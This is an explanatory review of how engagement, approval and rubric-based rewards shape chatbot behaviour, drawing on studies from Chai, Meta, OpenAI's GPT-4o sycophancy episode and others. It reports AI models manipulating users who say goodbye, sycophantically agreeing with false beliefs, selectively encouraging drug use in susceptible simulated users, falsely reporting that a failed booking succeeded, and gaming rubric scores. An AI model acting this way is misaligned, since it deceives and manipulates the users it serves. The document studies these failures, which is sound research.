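The case for rewarding engagement rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their answers to questions. A user knows better than any labeller whether a story was gripping, and shows it by spending time on the next chapter. Bored users can leave, and those who still come back after a month have had plenty of time to see through a gimmick.

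Irvine and colleagues used two main labels. Under the first, a reply was good if the conversation continued after it, so the last reply or last few replies of every conversation counted as bad. Under the second, a reply was good if the user did not press the button to request a different one. A small reward model learned to predict each label. At every turn the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

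The company randomly assigned new users to one of these reward models, to a third that predicted both events together, or to none. The table compares each reward model's users with those who had none, over 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
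| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The figures for returning users are relative changes, with margins of error of about 4.5 points. If 10 in 100 new users would have come back without the combined reward model, 13 would have come back with it.

Chai changed the replies and measured the result, so its experiment is much stronger evidence about cause and effect than the logs of XiaoIce or Zo. Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going increased its length by more than six times as much as rewarding replies that satisfied users, but brought back only half as many extra users. Longer conversations did not drive people away, but length was a poor guide even to the company's own goal of bringing users back.

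The experiment did not measure whether the users who came back were glad they had. The app asked for star ratings, but 84% of them were the maximum of four, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length. Users also react to things other than the reply. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

Choosing the best of four replies is also very mild optimisation. It moves the policy a KL distance of only log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64, by the formula for best-of-n selection. The results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot trained on the same reward for thousands of steps.

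### Replies to a goodbye

Under Chai's first label, a polite goodbye counts as a bad reply because it is usually the last one in a conversation, while a reply that stops the user from leaving counts as a good one.

Companion apps try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

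The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, produced no such replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies (with a more neutral version of the polite one) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

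| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

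People's questionnaire answers linked the extra messages to anger generally, and to curiosity in the case of the "one more thing" reply, rather than to enjoyment. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go. If the reward were based on time spent, all of this would count as success.

A company that watched for users quitting would probably notice the harm done by the clingy and coercive replies. But the most effective tactic, the hint at something left unsaid, raised the number of messages about sixteenfold and did not make people more inclined to quit. (The second experiment measured intentions, after a single exchange that people only read about. Repeated use might annoy them more.)

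These experiments show that such replies prolong conversations, but not that training on engagement produced the replies. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the apps' replies came from optimisation, developers' instructions or something else. Chai, which had published its engagement rewards two years earlier, used the tactics least often of the five apps that used them.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics fit both the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns (designs that undermine consumers' autonomy) and the EU AI Act's provisions on manipulative techniques. This is their interpretation of the rules, not a regulator's decision.

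### Training on hearts

Meta tried momentary approval as a reward. Users of its assistant can react to a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

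Before training the chatbot on the new reward model, the team checked it much as dialogue researchers had checked their metrics. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly on the score.

The team then trained three policies that differed only in how much hearts counted, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

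| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data, and the policy learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the policy with the highest weight wished them a fantastic day and said "bye" turn after turn. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

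Jaques and colleagues' unpenalised chatbot asked a question every turn, while Meta's tried to end the conversation. Each behaviour was associated with the chatbot's reward in ordinary conversations, but training made it excessive. The 28% rise is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of first-day replies that a new user gave a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, even after the team adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. People who like the assistant may both give hearts and come back, in which case training for more hearts would not necessarily improve retention. Han and colleagues do not report whether it did.

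### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

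OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

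A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering reply, and the thumbs-up reward adds 2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery scores −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training now encourages it. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

Several checks failed to stop the release. The new model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model in a live test and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were not specifically looking for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

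The live test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also become part of the reward. A model trained to please users in the moment will tend to do well on a test of whether it does so. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. The earlier post promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback. OpenAI has separately rejected time spent as a measure of ChatGPT's success, but that policy would not have prevented this episode, which involved users' approval.

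Neither post reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The company calls its account an early assessment and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse. The behaviour arrived with the update, which is good evidence that the update as a whole caused it, but how much the thumbs-up data contributed is unknown.

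### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Sycophancy was common before OpenAI added that reward. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even tentatively, reduced the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%.

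Later models still do this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong belief an average of 63.7% of the time after a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X". Anthropic reported in a 2026 post, quoted by Willison, that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, and described these topics as exceptions. The studies measured different things, so their figures do not show a trend.

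To see whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although they also favoured truthful replies.

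No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify a small effect on a single choice, as it does a small bonus for length. If agreement raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 11.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared the model's scores for persuasive replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the misconception. The model scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human labellers also became less reliable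 as the misconceptions got harder.

Yet optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that preferences are partly responsible.

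*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user was right. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. Validation often helped most where agreeing was appropriate, so a developer who penalised all agreement would also penalise many good replies.

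### Targeting susceptible users

Users who give a chatbot a thumbs-up often hold the misconception being discussed, unlike the labellers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, who read about misconceptions they did not share. Because the chatbot has just been talking to the user who rates it, it can learn to treat people differently according to what each of them rewards.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while still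 giving everyone else sound advice.

A small calculation shows why this pays. Suppose sound advice earns 0.5 points from ordinary users and −1 from susceptible ones, while encouragement earns −1 and +1. With 2% of users susceptible, the average rewards are:

Sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.47

Encouragement for everyone: −0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96

Each group gets what it rewards: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51

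The third policy wins by only 0.04 points. A developer who looked at average satisfaction would see a slight improvement, and a tester who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones.

Standard tests did not detect the change either. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original. A reward model trained on paid labellers' choices carries less of this risk, because the policy usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its reply.

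In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the error. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. After the researchers had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, did little to reduce harmful advice in the drug-use setting, though it improved the model's benchmark scores.

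Williams and colleagues ran all of this on simulated users, whose reactions they designed to be exploitable. The experiment shows what a policy can learn if such users exist and reveal themselves in conversation, but not how many there are or whether any company's chatbot has learned to target them.

### What people think later

Momentary approval can also mislead when users are not unusually susceptible. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" (warm, personal and interested in a bond with the user) and randomly assigned participants to the different versions.

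After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. A reward model trained on first impressions, as most are, would therefore have overestimated how much people would like the warmer chatbots after a month.

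Meanwhile, people grew more attached. They were sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, and this difference widened over the four weeks. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although the month of conversations did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. This weakens the argument from revealed preference, because someone may come back to a chatbot on day 30 out of attachment, even if they enjoy it less than they did at first.

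Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could undermine users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. In high-risk subjects, it found that these conversations were more common in months when the subject was more popular. According to the paper, this correlation does not establish that users prefer such conversations.

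None of these studies used later endorsement as a reward. One obstacle is working out which replies led to the user's judgment. If a user receives 300 replies from a chatbot in a month and then says that it gave bad advice, the reward model has one label for all 300. Han and colleagues found that signals only loosely tied to particular replies, such as retention, can be much harder to predict than hearts.

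Asking users later whether they endorse the advice would probably miss some harm as well. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. If they still believed a month later that they had been right, they would probably still endorse the advice. The other person in the conflict might disagree, but can't rate the chatbot.

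## Does scoring named qualities separately give a better signal?

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked a reply's accuracy, its warmth or its agreement with them. A star rating for a whole conversation is just as vague. So dialogue researchers often asked about specific qualities instead, such as whether the chatbot repeated itself, listened or made sense. Some developers now build rewards for language models the same way, with a separate score for each quality.

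### Changing one quality at a time

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested which qualities people care about by deliberately changing them in a small neural chatbot, trained on the same kind of conversations as the ConvAI2 entrants. The 28 versions tested differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were (a measure of specificity), how closely their replies matched the last message, and how many questions they asked.

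To control questions, the researchers trained the chatbot with an extra input that set the share of replies containing a question mark. For repetition and relatedness, they adjusted the score of each possible next word w as the chatbot wrote:

score(w) = log p(w) + Σ λᵢ fᵢ(w)

Here p(w) is the chatbot's own probability for the word w, fᵢ(w) measures a feature of the word, and λᵢ sets how much that feature counts. A strongly negative λ on word pairs the chatbot had already used stopped it from repeating itself. The study tested both methods for controlling specificity.

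Over 100 crowdworkers talked to each version for six turns and then answered eight questions. The table gives some of the averages, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters. The scales run from 1 to 4, and higher is better except for question-asking, where 3 is ideal and 4 means too many questions.

| Version | Engagingness | Listening | Question-asking | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2.29 | 2.47 | 2.42 | 1.71 |
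| Less repetition | 2.82 | 3.10 | 2.62 | 2.40 |
| Less repetition, questions in 66% of replies | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.66 | 2.35 |
| Questions in nearly every reply | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.79 | 2.19 |
| People | 3.04 | 3.32 | 2.44 | 3.35 |

Reducing repetition helped most. In the uncontrolled version, 47% of the chatbot's word pairs had appeared in its earlier replies, compared with 5% in human conversations. More specific wording and more questions each raised engagingness a little further, though the gains were not much larger than the margins of error. Relating replies more closely to the last message did not help.

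The best version was almost as engaging as a person but still seemed much less human, a difference that a single "quality" score would have hidden. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot need not be human-like to be enjoyable, but they do not explain the gap. Some of it may come from the questions. Workers rated engagingness by how much they enjoyed the chat, and humanness by whether they thought their partner was a bot. One odd reply can convince a worker that the partner is a bot without spoiling the conversation.

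### Yes-or-no questions about every reply

On a larger scale, Amazon had annotators read about 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations and answer five separate yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*). Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* that Amazon used this format because annotators worked much faster than when asked to rate coherence and engagement directly.

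Amazon then trained a model to predict the answers. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Question about the reply | Share of "yes" | Model's accuracy | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it comprehensible? | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| Is it on topic? | 45% | 64% | 55% |
| Is it interesting? | 16% | 83% | 84% |
| Is there a natural way to continue? | 71% | 75% | 71% |
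| Is it irrelevant or inappropriate? | 44% | 93% | 56% |

The model was good at detecting bad replies, but interestingness was among the hardest qualities for it to label. Its accuracy on that quality was no better than if it had labeled every reply uninteresting. Yet its predicted score for interestingness had the strongest correlation with the overall human evaluation, at 0.4, compared with 0.2 for comprehensibility.

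Yi and colleagues used four of these scores to choose among 15 candidate replies. To combine the scores, they trained a small network to prefer whichever of two candidates had the higher BLEU score against the original reply. BLEU, the word-overlap metric that earlier studies had discredited, therefore determined how much each of the new qualities counted. The team reports that human judges still preferred the resulting replies, especially when it also used the scores during training.

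### Marking specific faults

Separate questions are useful only if people answer each one consistently and their answers differ between questions. Lowe and colleagues dropped narrower questions for ADEM because the answers were often either inconsistent or too similar across questions. When Smith and colleagues compared the standard BlenderBot with the Reddit-only version turn by turn, asking workers which reply sounded more human gave the same result as asking which one they preferred.

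Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, replaced broad qualities with concrete behaviours. In their method, ABC-Eval, annotators mark each reply that contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, rather than rating consistency from 1 to 5. The 16 labels also include repeating information, ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong and reacting badly to someone's emotions.

The researchers collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. Annotators labeled the conversations using ABC-Eval. For comparison, they rated each reply and each whole conversation on eight broader qualities, and compared pairs of conversations on the same qualities. On the 100 conversations that two people annotated, agreement was higher for most ABC-Eval labels than for most of the ratings or comparisons.

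That agreement took work to achieve. In the first pilot, annotators handled four to nine labels at once, and agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Splitting the labels into smaller tasks raised agreement among graduate students from 0.39 to 0.50, although the pilots were tiny. In the full study, annotators also had to practise on three conversations and pass a test on the third.

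The next table shows how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could tell apart given the same number of conversations per chatbot.

| Behaviour and related quality | Behaviour marked | Rating per reply | Rating per conversation | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself (consistency) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gets a fact wrong (informativeness) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
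| Lacks empathy (emotional understanding) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Is irrelevant (relevance) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Marking every reply yields more data than rating a conversation once, which probably explains part of the advantage. But it can't explain why marking behaviours also beat rating every reply on three of the four rows. When the researchers used the labels together to predict how students had rated their conversations, most of the important behaviours added information that the others did not, while ratings of whole conversations were largely redundant with one another. This answers part of Lowe and colleagues' objection. Their narrower questions may have failed because they were still questions of taste.

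The labels are also more useful for improving a chatbot. Between 15% and 20% of the chatbots' replies contained an error of common sense, and about 10% ignored the user. A developer can work on either problem but can't tell what to fix from an average rating of 3.4.

But applying the final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 for rating the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues still think a whole-conversation rating may be the best and cheapest measure of overall quality, and recommend using ABC-Eval alongside it.

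### From labels to rewards

To train a policy on such labels, a developer needs a model that can apply them. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on nine ABC-Eval behaviours in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*. The model often did better than classifiers built for a single behaviour, but worse than people. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions meant for human annotators, and adding the annotators' examples made the model's answers worse. It tended to skip replies when labelling a whole conversation, so they had it judge one reply and one behaviour at a time.

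DeepMind had already used separate judgements in the reward for its 2022 chatbot Sparrow. The developers wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. They asked people to try to make the chatbot break a particular rule, then trained a model to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. Sparrow's reward combined these predictions with an ordinary reward model's score. After training, people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

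Multi-attribute reward models apply the same idea to qualities that vary by degree. HelpSteer's raters, for example, scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a reward model can learn to predict all five scores. With a capable language model as judge, a developer can write down the criteria instead of collecting ratings. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model for spoken conversation this way, using a generative reward model and explicit rubrics for the interaction.

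*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor simulated students in mathematics. A judge model scores each finished dialogue on eight qualities, including accuracy, not giving the answer away, adapting to the student and emotional support. If the tutor abandons the problem halfway, every score becomes zero.

### Who sets the weights?

The developer still has to turn several scores into one reward. Suppose someone asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Reply A explains the procedure correctly but curtly, and a judge gives it 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth. Reply B is kind but leaves out a step, and gets 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth.

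With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth:

A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

With equal weights:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

With β at 0.1 and the same ratings for both replies, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of A over B by 1.8 under the first weighting, and the odds of B over A by 2.7 under the second.

Published results can be just as sensitive to how qualities are weighted. On PEARL's eight qualities, GPT-5.1 averaged 85.7 and the trained tutor, a smaller model, averaged 84.2, but GPT-5.1 gave answers away far more often. If avoiding that counted double, the tutor would lead by 83.3 to 81.9.

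PARADISE and USR fit the weights to people's overall ratings instead of choosing them by hand. But if those ratings don't reflect a quality, the fitted weights won't either. In the ABC-Eval study, factual errors distinguished all six pairs of chatbots but poorly predicted students' ratings of the conversations. A regression on those ratings would have given accuracy little weight, either because the students did not notice the errors or because they did not mind them in small talk.

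PEARL points out that even when qualities are weighted equally in a plain average, those whose scores vary most can dominate training. Suppose a tutor produces two dialogues for the same problem. The first scores 0.9 for not giving the answer away and 0.5 for emotional support, and the second scores 0.1 and 0.7. The first has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.4. PEARL instead standardises each quality within the group of dialogues before averaging. The first dialogue then gets +1 for not giving the answer away and −1 for emotional support, the second gets the reverse, and they tie.

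This stops one quality from dominating the rest, but it also treats a gap of 0.2 on one quality as equal to a gap of 0.8 on another, even if the smaller gap is mostly noise in the judge's scores. PEARL first rounds the scores to five levels, which removes some of the smallest differences.

In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the weight given to each quality during training. Their system, AnthroDial, imitates a person chatting in a Chinese messaging app. It estimates how good the policy currently is at each of ten qualities and gives more weight to the weak ones, because fixed weights can keep rewarding what the policy already does well. Some faults are too serious to be offset by strengths elsewhere, so a dialogue containing one scores zero on the benchmark.

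### Meeting the criteria without improving

A policy can exploit the score for a named quality just as it can exploit an overall score. In a study by See and colleagues, the chatbot that asked a question in nearly every reply came closest to the ideal on question-asking, ahead of real people. Only 11.9% of workers said it asked too many questions. Yet workers enjoyed talking to it less than to the version that asked questions in two thirds of its replies. A developer who rewarded the question-asking score would have chosen the less enjoyable chatbot.

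Their experiment with relatedness went wrong in a similar way. They measured relatedness by the similarity of word vectors. Raising its weight increased the average similarity from 0.14 to 0.44, 0.67 and 0.73, but workers' unadjusted scores for listening fell from 3.37 to 3.27, 3.03 and 2.69. At high weights, the chatbot answered a question about coffee with a list of drinks.

Finch and colleagues found an extreme case while choosing chatbots for their study. A chatbot called CEM had state-of-the-art reported results for empathetic replies, but its conversations averaged 1.1 out of 5. When a student asked what it did for work, it answered, "I am sure you will do great!" CEM's developers had built it to give single replies, which also contributed to the low score, but a chatbot clearly needs more than encouragement to hold a good conversation.

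None of these systems used a modern language model as the judge, and a modern model would not mistake a list of drinks for a good answer. The recent dialogue systems show less clearly whether rubrics make today's reward models harder to exploit. PEARL raised its starting model's average score from 69.1 to 84.2. The largest gain, from 37.0 to 82.6, was in encouraging students to reflect on their own thinking. The tutor first learned to imitate dialogues by DeepSeek-V3.2, but that model scored only 45.1 on this quality, so most of the gain probably came from reinforcement learning.

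The evaluation used a different judge from the one in training, which guards against tricks that work on only one model. But it scored the same eight qualities, so a tutor could do well either by helping students reflect or by adding a stock question that any judge would count as an invitation to reflect. Blind comparisons by teachers are better evidence, and Chang and colleagues report that such comparisons confirmed PEARL's advantage over other open tutoring systems. But those systems differ from PEARL in many ways, so the comparisons do not isolate the benefit of scoring the qualities separately.

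AnthroDial's results have the same limitation. Its 27-billion-parameter version met the benchmark's strict standard in 39% of cases, compared with 32% for the best model without this training. Training and evaluation use the same ten qualities, which Song and colleagues present as an advantage. This makes faults easy to trace, but the benchmark can't detect damage to any other quality.

### What belongs on the list

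Developers can also disagree completely about the criteria. Sparrow's rules forbade it from pretending to be human, while AnthroDial gives a dialogue a score of zero if it reveals that the speaker is an AI. A judge could apply either rule with perfect consistency, but more annotators or a better model would not settle which one a chatbot should follow.

Some faults become apparent only after a chatbot has them. The organizers of ConvAI2, for example, did not think to score excessive questions until people reread the conversations. An overall rating can reflect such a fault but gives little help in finding the cause. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) tries to identify which turns affected the rating, rather than which qualities. A language model reads a long conversation and one participant's final rating, then divides that rating among the other speaker's turns so that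 the parts add up to the total. The paper reports that training on these divided ratings improved human evaluations of conversation quality.

A language model estimates the division, so it may be wrong, but the method doesn't need a list of qualities. Similarly, Sparrow's developers kept a general preference score alongside their 23 rules because a reply can follow every rule and still be useless.
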